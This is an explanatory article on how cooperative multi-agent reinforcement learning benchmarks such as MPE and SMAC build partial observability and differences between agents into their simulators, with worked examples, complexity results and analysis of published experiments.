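# Partial observability and heterogeneous agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks

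## How a simulator hides information and makes agents differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the task's designer assigns to good and bad outcomes. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and all receive the same reward. For example, when two drones search a field for a lost hiker, both are rewarded if either finds the hiker, so neither gains by outdoing the other. Researchers test training methods for such teams on benchmarks, which are mostly simulated games and robot tasks with fixed scoring rules.

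Many of these benchmarks share partial observability and heterogeneity with real teams of robots. Partial observability means that each agent receives information about only part of the simulated world. Heterogeneity means that the agents differ in their sensors, abilities, goals or learned behaviour. How programmers build these features into the simulator determines whether a task requires cooperation among agents that differ in these ways and have incomplete information.

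### The Dec-POMDP

In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined the model that most of the field now uses, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*;
- a set of states, where a state *s* is a complete description of the simulated world at one moment;
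- for each agent *i*, a set of actions *A_i*;
- a transition function *T(s′ | s, a)*, the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agents take the joint action *a* = (*a_1*, …, *a_n*);
- for each agent *i*, a set of observations *O_i* that it might receive;
- an observation function *O(o | s′, a)*, the probability of the joint observation *o* = (*o_1*, …, *o_n*), of which agent *i* receives only *o_i*;
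- a reward function *R(s, a)*, which yields one number for the whole team;
- a starting state, or a probability for each possible one, and a horizon *h*, the number of steps in an episode. Many versions add a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It can use only what that agent has observed and done so far. A recurrent policy uses a network with a memory of past observations, while a feed-forward or reactive policy responds only to the current one. An open-loop policy ignores observations and plays back a fixed sequence of actions. The goal is to find a joint policy, consisting of one policy per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

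The decentralised tiger, a toy problem, illustrates these parts. Two agents stand before two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. Both arrangements are equally likely, and the state is simply which one holds. At each step an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. The team loses 1 point for each agent that listens, and the listener locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. If both agents open the treasure door, the team earns 20 points. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100.

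Suppose each agent listens once and then acts only on what it heard. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they disagree with probability 0.255. Opening the doors is then worth 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2 points. If the agents could share what they heard, they would open a door only when they agreed and otherwise lose 2 points by listening again, and the same step would be worth about +12.8. Their hearing is equally poor in both cases, so the 25-point difference comes from not knowing what the other agent heard.

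### Restricting the view

A simulator always holds the complete state in memory because it needs it to compute the next step. To hide information, a designer writes an observation function, which is code that reads the full state and returns the list of numbers or the image that goes into each agent's network. Small changes to this function can produce quite different tasks. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three versions of the single-player search in Battleship, all with the same game rules. In one, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. In another, it receives a grid of all its past hits and misses, so memory adds nothing. In the third, it receives the positions of the ships.

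Multi-agent simulators restrict views in roughly seven ways, often several at once:

- A distance radius leaves out everything beyond a set range. The quadcopters in HeMAC, the benchmark of drones and ground vehicles that Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge*, introduced, have a short-range sensor that covers all 360 degrees.
- A grid window gives the agent a small patch of a tiled map centred on itself, as in the path-finding tasks of Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2025), in *POGEMA*.
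- A viewing cone keeps only what lies within some angle ahead, like the forward camera on HeMAC's fixed-wing drones, which reaches further than the quadcopters' sensor.
- Blocked line of sight removes whatever stands behind an obstacle. In Softmax's *vizdoom deathmatch*, a four-against-four arena game, walls cut off each player's 90-degree cone.
- Masking blanks particular entries whatever their distance, as the card game Hanabi does with a player's own hand.
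- Splitting features between agents gives each of them a different piece of what the team needs. In the Speaker-Listener task, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, describe it, one agent observes the goal but cannot move, and the other moves but learns about the goal only through a narrow message channel.
- A first-person camera replaces the list of numbers with a rendered image from the agent's own position.

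The camera is the newest of these in purely cooperative benchmarks. *COMRAD* (Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin, ICML 2026) sets its tasks in the first-person shooter Doom. Some scenarios require different roles, some require simultaneous actions, and some require finding a way through a map. A generator called DoomGen varies the layouts within each scenario. Training runs at about 25,000 frames per second, which matters because agents that learn from images need a lot of them. Nguyen and colleagues tried seven training methods and found the scenarios hard for current ones. A low score is somewhat ambiguous, though, because an image combines limited range, a viewing cone and blocked sight, and also requires the network to recognise objects from pixels. A team may therefore fail because of poor perception rather than poor cooperation.

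Some cooperative benchmarks hide no information from the agents. In the short scenarios of Google Research Football, a few simulated players try to score against scripted opponents. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that each player's observation fully describes the state. The players still have to coordinate, but none has information that a teammate lacks.

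A simulator can also hide part of the state without making much difference. Tao and colleagues studied single-agent control tasks that mask either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's body. Contrary to their expectations, agents with memory and masked readings outscored memoryless agents with full readings more often than not. Something other than missing information, such as the type of network, was limiting the scores. Testing cooperation in a team further requires meaningful partial observability, where one agent observes something relevant to another's action that the other neither knows nor can infer from its own observation.

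### Four kinds of difference between agents

*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) divides heterogeneity into physical and behavioural. Physically different agents have different hardware or limits on how they move. Behaviourally different agents can respond differently to the same input, whether or not their bodies differ. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) uses finer categories and ties each to one function in the formal model, but four kinds are enough for reading benchmarks.

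Agents may differ in their sensors, which gives them different observation functions. They may also differ in their actions and abilities. Hu and colleagues divide these differences into how the world affects an agent (a building blocks a low-flying drone but not a high-flying one) and how an agent affects the world. For combat games, *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups actions by whether they affect only the agent itself (moving), allies (healing) or enemies (attacking).

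Differences in goals are harder to fit into a cooperative task. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of benchmarks, calls a task "cooperative" only if all agents receive the same reward at each step, and a Dec-POMDP has only one reward function. Agents can still have separate jobs while sharing a reward. Bettini and colleagues give the example of a rescue team in which one robot clears debris and the others search, and the team reward is the sum of the rewards for each job.

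Agents can differ in their sensors, abilities and goals, which the simulator's code defines, or in their behaviour, which they learn in training. For example, two identical drones may learn to divide the work, with one surveying a site from far away and directing the other to spots that need a closer look. Researchers can measure whether a task rewards this division of labour by calculating the heterogeneity gain, which is the best reward when agents may behave differently minus the best reward when all must behave alike.

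Researchers disagree on when a team counts as heterogeneous. Yu and colleagues call agents homogeneous if their observation and action spaces are identical. By that definition, every team they studied in SMAC, a benchmark of StarCraft battles, is homogeneous, including those that mix fighters with a healer. Dansereau and colleagues list some of the same battles as partly heterogeneous because the units' abilities differ. Hu and colleagues define heterogeneity much more broadly. They say two agents differ in observation if there is any state in which they would receive different observations, which, read literally, includes two identical robots standing in different places.

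In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) avoid this problem by testing whether agents can be swapped. Two agents have the same structural type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, leaves every joint policy's score unchanged. Two identical robots in different places pass this test because swapping their positions along with their names changes nothing. They also show that a team with a single shared reward can contain several structural types, and that different behaviour under one policy does not prove that agents belong to different types.

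These definitions establish only whether two agents differ. To measure how much they differ, Hu and colleagues average the distance between the agents' functions over situations that come up during training. In a test with two pairs of agents moving to landmarks, the combined distance was much smaller within a pair than between pairs.

### What the code does with unlike agents

Most cooperative work trains a mixed team with parameter sharing, in which all agents, or all agents of one type, share the weights of one network that learns from the experience of every agent using it. Giving every agent its own network is more direct but less common, because learning is slow when each network learns only from its own agent's experience.

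Plain sharing works poorly when agents must respond differently to the same observation. If two agents with the same observation must walk through different doors, a shared reactive network gives both the same probability *p* of choosing the left door, so they split up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The usual remedy is an agent index, a number or label that the programmer adds to each observation. The network can then learn "if 1, go left; if 2, go right", and the pair succeeds every time.

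*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding an agent's label to its observations lets any number of agents share one network and still follow different policies. Each observation *o* of agent *i* becomes the pair (*o*, *i*), so no two agents ever give the network the same input. A single function can therefore represent all the separate policies, including the optimal ones, by using the label to select the action that agent's own policy would have taken. The paper describes this result as convergence to optimal policies, but the proof establishes only that a suitable shared policy exists, and training may still fail to find it.

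Unequal sensors and controls also create a practical problem, because a standard network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If a drone reports 20 numbers and a truck 12, the programmer appends eight zeros to the truck's list, which is called zero-padding. There are two ways to handle outputs. If the drone has five actions and the truck three, the network can have one output for every distinct action, up to eight in all, and each agent ignores those it cannot perform. *Specializing Inter-Agent Communication in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information* (2020) uses this method and reports faster training than with a separate module for each class of agent. Alternatively, the network can have only five outputs, and the truck uses the first three. This makes the network smaller, but the same output may now mean "climb" for the drone and "turn left"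 for the truck, and the network has to rely on the index to distinguish them.

Both devices have drawbacks. Dansereau and colleagues warn that padding enlarges the inputs and outputs and can slow learning considerably, and that converting a continuous control such as a steering angle into a few discrete choices may remove useful options. Bettini and colleagues regard index-based differences as merely "apparent" heterogeneity. In their simulations and real-robot experiments, teams with separate weights coped better with noise than shared networks that had learned to imitate different roles. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) runs its experiments both with and without weight sharing because the choice is known to affect the final returns. An algorithm's score on a heterogeneous benchmark therefore depends partly on how the implementation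 handles weight sharing, agent labels and zero-padding.

### Why cooperation becomes harder

A single agent with a limited view can track the probability of each hidden state and update it after every observation. An agent in a team cannot do this alone, because what happens next also depends on its teammates' actions, which depend on observations it never received. To act optimally, it would need a joint probability distribution over the state and its teammates' histories or policies. Tessera and colleagues note that computing this distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so practical methods use recurrent networks in the hope that their memory captures enough of it.

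The shared reward also makes it hard to assign credit to individual actions. When a scout spots a target and a slower vehicle collects it forty steps later, both receive the same reward at the same moment, and the reward doesn't show that the scout's early left turn was the action that mattered. Differences between agents make learning harder still, because each type has less experience to learn from. Six identical robots sharing one network supply six examples of the same job per step, whereas three types with two robots each supply only two examples per type. The types can't easily make up for this by sharing experience, since what a drone learns about avoiding buildings is of little use to a truck.

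Bernstein and colleagues determined the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether some joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP reaches a given expected reward, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete. For two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of the multi-agent problem, and if the complexity classes EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe, no exponential-time algorithm can either.

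The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a two-agent task. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a huge square board under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. In the task, the simulator picks two squares at random and gives each agent the location of one, and each agent must name the tile that belongs there. The simulator penalises answers that break the rules when the squares coincide or touch. Since neither agent knows which square the other received, the pair can be sure of avoiding penalties only if both answer from one legal tiling of the whole board, agreed in advance. Finding a perfect joint policy therefore means solving the puzzle. The construction works even when the agents' combined observations always identify the state, so dividing the information between agents is enough to make the task hard.

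A deterministic policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had so far. With two possible observations, an agent faces one situation at the first step (before it has observed anything), two at the second and four at the third, so seven over three steps. With two actions to choose from in each, there are 2^7 = 128 policies. Over five steps there are 31 situations and 2^31 policies, a little over two billion, and a team of two has 2^62 joint policies, more than four quintillion. These are worst-case counts, and Tessera and colleagues stress that they do not make any particular benchmark hard. A task with this many policies may well have a simple one that scores perfectly.

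### The baseline algorithms

In practice, nobody searches through all these policies. Most work uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Training can use the full state, because the simulator already contains it, but each trained agent acts only on local information. Three algorithms are often used as baselines.

IPPO (independent PPO) and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) build on PPO, a method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can shift in a single update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. Each agent's critic in IPPO uses only that agent's local information, while the critic in MAPPO receives the global state. Agents don't need the critic during execution, so MAPPO's agents still act without seeing the global state.

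QMIX, from *QMIX* (2018), learns a value *Q_i* for each of an agent's actions given that agent's history, and a mixing network combines the agents' values into a team value *Q_tot*. The mixing is monotonic, meaning that raising any *Q_i* never lowers *Q_tot*. So if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the joint action also maximizes *Q_tot*. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an agent's actions therefore keep the same ranking whatever its teammates do at that moment. In the two-door task above, left is better for one agent if and only if the other goes right, so the ranking changes and QMIX cannot represent the task's rewards exactly.

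*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that MAPPO and IPPO typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks. This is evidence about the value of global information during training. It doesn't show whether the acting agents need information they lack, because both methods restrict them in the same way. A poor score also doesn't necessarily mean that hidden information was the obstacle. On the football scenarios, where every player receives the full state, Yu and colleagues measured success rates of 66% to 95% for PPO and only 3% to 16% for QMIX.

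## The Multi-Agent Particle Environment: a speaker who sees and a listener who moves

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a set of small two-dimensional tasks in which disc-shaped agents move among fixed points called landmarks and, in some tasks, send each other messages. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) released it with a new training method in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. OpenAI has since archived the original code. The Farama Foundation continued the tasks in PettingZoo, its library of multi-agent environments, and now keeps them in a separate package, MPE2, that still works with PettingZoo's tools (Farama Foundation, *MPE (moved to MPE2)*).

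By default an episode lasts 25 steps, and agents and landmarks start at random points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each axis. Farama Foundation's *MPE* lists three tasks as cooperative: Speaker-Listener, Simple Reference and Simple Spread. Each has an observation function of only a few dozen lines, so a reader can work out exactly what information each agent lacks.

| Task and agent | Observation | Size | Actions | Reward at each step |
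|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener: speaker | colour of the target (3) | 3 | 3 messages | minus the listener's squared distance to the target |
| Speaker-Listener: listener | own velocity (2), relative positions of landmarks (6), message (3) | 11 | 5 moves | same as the speaker's |
| Simple Reference: both agents | own velocity (2), relative positions of landmarks (6), colour of the partner's target (3), partner's message (10) | 21 | 10 messages × 5 moves = 50 | minus a weighted sum of both agents' distances to their targets |
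| Simple Spread: all three agents | own velocity (2), own position (2), relative positions of landmarks (6) and teammates (4), message slots (4) | 18 | 5 moves | minus the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, and a penalty for the agent's own collisions |

The five moves are left, right, up, down and staying put. The table follows the code because the documentation differs from it in places. Farama Foundation's *Simple Speaker Listener* lists ten messages for the speaker, while the code below that list allows three. For Simple Reference, the header of Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_reference.simple_reference* gives observation sizes of 8 and 10, but the observation function returns 21 numbers.

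### What a message is worth

In Speaker-Listener, one of three landmarks (red, green or blue) is the target. The speaker observes only the target's colour, not the positions of the landmarks or the listener. The listener observes the landmarks' positions, always in the same order, so it can tell them apart, but it can identify the target only if the speaker's message depends on the colour. This is a clear case of meaningful partial observability. The agents are also physically heterogeneous, since the speaker cannot move and the listener cannot speak.

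To see how much the speaker's knowledge helps, suppose the landmarks form a triangle with sides of length 1, and ignore the listener's travel time. The penalty at each step is the squared distance from the listener to the target.

- If the listener goes to a random corner, it is right a third of the time, at a cost of 0. Otherwise it is one side away, at a cost of 1. The average cost is 2/3.
- If it waits at the centre, it is 1/√3 from every corner, so the cost is always 1/3.
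- If the speaker uses a different message for each landmark, the listener goes to the right corner and the cost is 0.

The speaker's information therefore adds 1/3 of a point per step to the best the listener can do alone. Comparing against random guessing instead would overstate the information's value by a factor of two.

The centre is the best place to wait because, for any point *x*, the average squared distance to the three corners equals the squared distance from *x* to the centre plus a constant *V*, the average squared distance from the centre to the corners. The average penalty is therefore *V* for waiting at the centre and 2*V* for going to a random corner, whatever the shape of the triangle. For landmarks placed at random as in MPE, *V* averages 4/9. A listener that ignores every message can halve its average penalty by learning to wait at the centre instead of picking a corner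 at random, so a rising reward curve doesn't show that the pair has begun to communicate.

This depends on the code's use of squared distance. Agents Lab describes the reward as plain distance. The average penalty would then be 0.58 at the centre of the triangle and 0.67 at a random corner, so the listener would gain much less by hedging.

The number of distinct messages matters too. With only two, the speaker could use one for red and the other for "green or blue". The listener would go to the red corner on the first message and halfway between the other two corners on the second, where the squared distance to either is 1/4. The average squared distance to the target would be 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. To do better, the speaker would have to communicate the colour over several steps, and the listener would have to remember the earlier messages. With three messages, the speaker can repeat the right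 one at every step. The message arrives one step late, but after that the listener can choose the right corner without memory.

### Why the pair may never start talking

Lowe and colleagues introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. They compared MADDPG with independent learners, which lack this information, including DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends.

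After 25,000 episodes of Speaker-Listener, MADDPG's listener reached the target in 84.0% of test episodes. The rate was 32.0% for DDPG and ranged from 24.8% down to 13.6% for the other four methods, with the lowest for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Lowe and colleagues observed that in failed runs the listener learned to ignore the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks, the same hedging solution as in the triangle. Even the low percentages overstate how often the pair communicated, because a listener heading for the middle sometimes reaches the right landmark by accident.

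Hedging is also hard to unlearn. If the listener ignores the messages, they don't affect the reward, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative. While they are uninformative, the listener is right to ignore them, so neither agent can improve by changing alone. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a related cause is an inconsistent learning signal, since the speaker is penalised even for a good message if the listener goes the wrong way. In support, they report that ordinary policy-gradient methods could learn a version in which the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step. A critic that takes in both agents' actions can separate the effect of the speaker's message from that of the listener's move.

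Hedging doesn't explain all the failures, though. With MPE's random layouts, a listener waiting in the middle would average no more than about 0.67 from the target. DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, averaged 0.754, which is close to that. REINFORCE averaged 3.333, further than the diagonal of the starting square, so at least some of its listeners had drifted far away and had not even learned to wait in the middle, which requires no communication.

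The comparison predates IPPO and MAPPO and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a task can be trivial to solve by hand and still be hard to learn. The 84% came from feed-forward policies, which confirms that the pair can mostly succeed without memory, although Tessera and colleagues found that recurrent policies score higher on all three cooperative tasks.

### Two agents that each know the other's target

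Simple Reference makes each agent both a speaker and a listener. Each has its own target among the three landmarks, but only its partner knows which one it is, so each must guide the other while moving. The two agents have identical sensors and controls and differ only in the private information each holds about the other's target. A task can therefore require agents to share information even when they are physically identical.

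The channel also has more messages than it needs, ten for three possible targets. Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent MAPPO agents on the three tasks and found that an agent's history influenced its actions least in this one. They attribute this to the information about the target being available again at every step.

By default, the two agents receive different rewards, which matters to anyone who treats the task as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent's reward is half local and half global. The documentation describes the local half as the agent's own distance to its target, but the code uses the partner's distance. The global half averages both distances, so an agent's total penalty is 0.75 times its partner's distance plus 0.25 times its own. Setting the local share to zero gives both agents the same reward. OpenAI's original *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* describes the reward in this task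 as collective.

### What Simple Spread hides

In Simple Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The code in Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* shows that the agents can observe almost all of the environment's state, so the task barely tests coordination under limited information, even though they cannot send messages.

The physical state consists of 18 numbers, which give the position and velocity of each agent and the position of each landmark. An agent's observation also has 18 entries, but four of them are message slots that are always zero because the agents are silent. The other 14 cover everything in the physical state except the velocities of the two teammates.

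An agent with memory can also recover its teammates' velocities. In OpenAI's code, an agent's position changes at each step by its velocity times 0.1. If a teammate's horizontal position goes from 0.20 to 0.25, its horizontal velocity is 0.5. All agents start at rest, so an agent that remembers only its previous observation can compute the full physical state throughout the episode.

The agents still have to agree on who goes where. If each picked a landmark at random, they would cover all three in only 6 of 27 cases, or 22%. But they all know the same positions, so each can work out which assignment has the shortest total distance and go to its own landmark. They can all follow the same policy, because their different positions are enough to send them to different landmarks. Unlike the two-door task in the previous section, Spread needs no agent index. It tests whether agents learn compatible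 choices, without requiring private information or different policies.

The results of Lowe and colleagues fit this reading. MADDPG had a large lead over DDPG on Speaker-Listener but a smaller one on Spread with three agents, where its average distance from the landmarks was 1.767, about 5% less than DDPG's 1.858. It also had fewer collisions, 0.209 per episode against DDPG's 0.375.

Tessera and colleagues conclude instead that agents in Spread rely on each other's private trajectories to avoid choosing the same landmark. In their trained teams, one agent's observations and history helped predict another's actions more in Spread than in the other two tasks. But with the observations listed above, the only physical fact hidden from other agents is an agent's velocity, which they can work out by remembering one earlier observation. The measurement describes the trained policies, which may depend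 on information that a good policy would not need.

The Farama Foundation now labels the default version "full observability". Version 1.0.0 of the new package, which Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) date to April 2026, added settings that limit an agent's observations to its nearest teammates or landmarks. Even with these settings, the hidden information may not be important, because agents can generally still solve the task by greedily covering landmarks near them, according to the current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*.

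### A leader with a wider view

Simple World Comm gives one agent a better view than its teammates, but it is not a purely cooperative task. Four pursuers, including a leader, chase two faster opponents around a map with two circular forests. An agent inside a forest is invisible to agents outside it, and the simulator replaces its relative position with zeros in their observations. The leader always sees everyone and can send one of four messages to the other pursuers.

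According to the code in Farama Foundation's *Simple World Comm*, the leader and the ordinary pursuers both receive 34 numbers. The forests blank out different entries for each role, a difference that can't be seen by comparing observation sizes. The leader also has 20 actions (four messages times five moves), while the others have five.

When a pursuer in the open loses sight of an opponent, it can infer that the opponent is in one of the two forests, and it knows where both forests are. The leader's extra knowledge is only which forest the opponent is in and where inside it. If both opponents hide, there are four possible assignments of opponents to forests, and the leader's four messages are just enough to distinguish them.

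A score on this task is hard to interpret, however, because the opponents learn too, so a team can score higher either because it shares information better or because its opponents are worse. In the simpler predator-prey task on which World Comm builds, Lowe and colleagues found that predators trained with MADDPG touched their prey 16.1 times per episode when the prey had learned with DDPG, but 11.0 times when the prey had also learned with MADDPG.

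### What fits in a small world

In such small tasks, a researcher can change one restriction while keeping everything else the same. Removing the speaker's message, or cutting the number of messages from three to two, lowers the best possible score by an amount that can be calculated before any training. If a trained pair scores below that new best, the problem lies in learning, since the pair had enough information to reach it.

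The same simplicity leaves out much of what makes partial observability difficult elsewhere. In Speaker-Listener, the private information is one of three colours, which the speaker knows from the start and which never changes during the episode. No agent has to search for anything, decide whether a report is out of date, or remember anything for long. One modified copy of the code, *multiagent particle envs*, adds a search problem by hiding everything more than 0.5 units away. Since objects typically start one to two units apart, the listener may know that it should go to the red landmark but not where that landmark is.

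In Multi Speaker-Listener, one of the larger versions, which Agents Lab describes, four towers guide four rovers that cannot see their surroundings. Each tower has five messages and must keep directing its rover as it moves, so naming the destination once is no longer enough. But each pair's reward depends only on its own rover's distance to its goal, so the task is closer to four separate two-agent problems than to one eight-agent problem.

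## SMAC and SMACv2: StarCraft battles with limited sight

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) replaces the discs and landmarks of MPE with battles of up to 27 agents. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, which uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players also gather resources and raise armies. Each agent controls one soldier, or unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy army. The team wins if it kills every enemy within a time limit, and researchers usually report the share of test battles won. SMAC became perhaps the most popular benchmark in the field, so its weaknesses affect many results.

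Most of SMAC's 14 maps are named after the units in them. On 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. On 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six.

### What a unit can see and do

Each agent observes only living units within its sight range of 9. For each of these units, it receives the distance, relative horizontal and vertical position, health, shield (extra protection that some units have) and unit type. It also receives the last actions of visible allies, and the height and walkability of eight points around it. The observation omits both dead units and those out of range, so an agent can't tell whether a missing teammate has died or moved out of range.

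The full state is available only during training. It covers every unit on the map and includes some facts that no agent observes, such as how long each ally must wait before it can attack again.

A living agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy. Only dead agents can take the "no-op" action. The total number of actions is therefore six plus the number of enemies, from 7 on the map with one enemy to 70 on the map with 64.

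Agents can attack only enemies within a shooting range of 6. The simulator enforces this with a mask, a list of the actions currently available to each agent. The mask also gives agents information, because an agent that is allowed to attack enemy 3 can infer that enemy 3 is alive and within range.

Units can see enemies up to a distance of 9 and shoot them up to a distance of 6. Any enemy that one unit can shoot is therefore visible to every teammate within 3 of that unit, so the sight limit matters mainly when the team spreads out.

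### Different soldiers with identical inputs and outputs

Six of the 14 maps mix unit types in the allied team. The types differ in health, speed, damage and the true range of their weapons. One type, the Medivac, heals allies and cannot attack. These physical differences can matter for tactics because some types are especially effective against others.

However, Samvelyan and colleagues gave every agent the same sight and shooting ranges, whatever the unit's values in the original game. If a Zealot attacks an enemy at a distance of 6, the game engine first moves it into striking distance. All agents on a map also have observation and action lists of the same length. A Medivac uses the attack outputs to choose an ally to heal instead of an enemy to attack. This is why, as the first section described, researchers disagree on whether these teams are heterogeneous.

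Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *FP3O*, tested whether such teams benefit from separate networks. With MAPPO, full parameter sharing raised the win rate from 43.8% to 87.5% on 6h_vs_8z and from 62.5% to 81.3% on 5m_vs_6m, two maps where all allied units are of one type. On two mixed maps, MAPPO won 93.8% of battles (3s5z) and 100% (bane_vs_bane) whether or not the agents shared weights. Feng and colleagues took SMAC's results as a sign that its agents are homogeneous. The scores on the mixed maps were too close to the maximum to reveal much advantage from separate networks, but they do show that a single network can control both unit types well.

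### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic doubt about whether SMAC's agents need their observations at all. Their argument starts with the best deterministic joint policy in an idealised case where every battle begins in the same state and the same joint action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

1. The starting state is fixed, so the agents' first observations and first actions are the same in every battle.
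2. Those actions always lead to the same second state, which fixes the second observations and actions.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the whole battle repeats exactly.

A team can get the best possible score with an open-loop policy, in which each agent replays a recorded sequence of actions without receiving any observations. Differences in what the agents can see therefore don't affect that score.

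To test how close SMAC comes to this case, Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and ordinary versions of MAPPO and QMIX. The ordinary policies received the usual observations plus the time step. The open-loop policies received only the time step and the agent's number, although their training used the full state. The team ran open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

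The table gives the results for the maps that Ellis and colleagues discuss. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| Map | Allies against enemies | Open-loop result | Value error, all features hidden | Value error, none hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots against the same | MAPPO matches the ordinary policy | – | – |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against the same | MAPPO matches the ordinary policy | – | – |
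| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against the same | MAPPO matches the ordinary policy | – | – |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings against the same | MAPPO matches the ordinary policy | – | – |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines against 1, 3 and 8 | QMIX does well | 8% | 3.8% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines against 9 | both do well, but far below the ordinary policies | 6.1% | 3.6% |
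| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines against 30 | both do well, but far below the ordinary policies | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | QMIX does well, MAPPO learns nothing | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | no good policy | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| corridor | 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | no good policy | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | no good policy | 12% | 5.2% |
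| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines against 6 | no good policy | 21% | 14% |

All four maps on which the open-loop policy matched the ordinary one have mixed teams. Of the six maps with mixed teams, the open-loop policies failed only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Agents in a mixed team don't need observations to divide the work, because each agent controls the same type of unit in every battle on a given map. An agent's number is therefore enough to tell whether it controls a Stalker or a Zealot, and training can find a suitable sequence of actions for each.

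The open-loop policies still received some information about the battle because, according to the appendix, Ellis and colleagues left the mask of available actions in place for both versions. For example, a policy might always prefer attacking enemy 1, then attacking enemy 2, then moving east. The unit walks east until enemy 1 comes into range, shoots it until it dies, and then turns to enemy 2. If all units have the same preferences, they concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, which is one of the main skills SMAC is meant to test. A fixed sequence of actions might do worse. But the mask contains only information the agent could have observed itself, so these wins didn't depend on teammates' private information.

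The four failures are also less informative than they look. On corridor, there may be a winning open-loop policy that training did not find. Samvelyan and colleagues had already suggested that the hardest maps, including corridor, are hard because agents rarely find a winning tactic while exploring.

### Predicting the value of a battle from the clock

The second experiment used *Q_tot*, QMIX's estimate of the reward the team will still earn. Ellis and colleagues recorded battles played by three trained QMIX teams per map. They then replaced some or all of the recorded features with zeros and trained a new network to predict the teams' *Q_tot* from them, using 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) as a percentage of the average *Q_tot*.

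When everything was hidden, the error stayed below 10% on seven of the nine maps tested. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the observations contribute little to the value and that SMAC therefore contains little randomness or relevant hidden information.

This is weaker evidence than the open-loop policies' wins. On corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the network predicted the value to within 9% without any features, yet the open-loop policies learned nothing useful. A well-trained team may win most battles in much the same way, so the remaining reward declines on a similar schedule and the time step is enough to predict it. To choose an action, however, an agent has to know which action is better, and the difference in value between two actions may be much smaller than 9% of the average.

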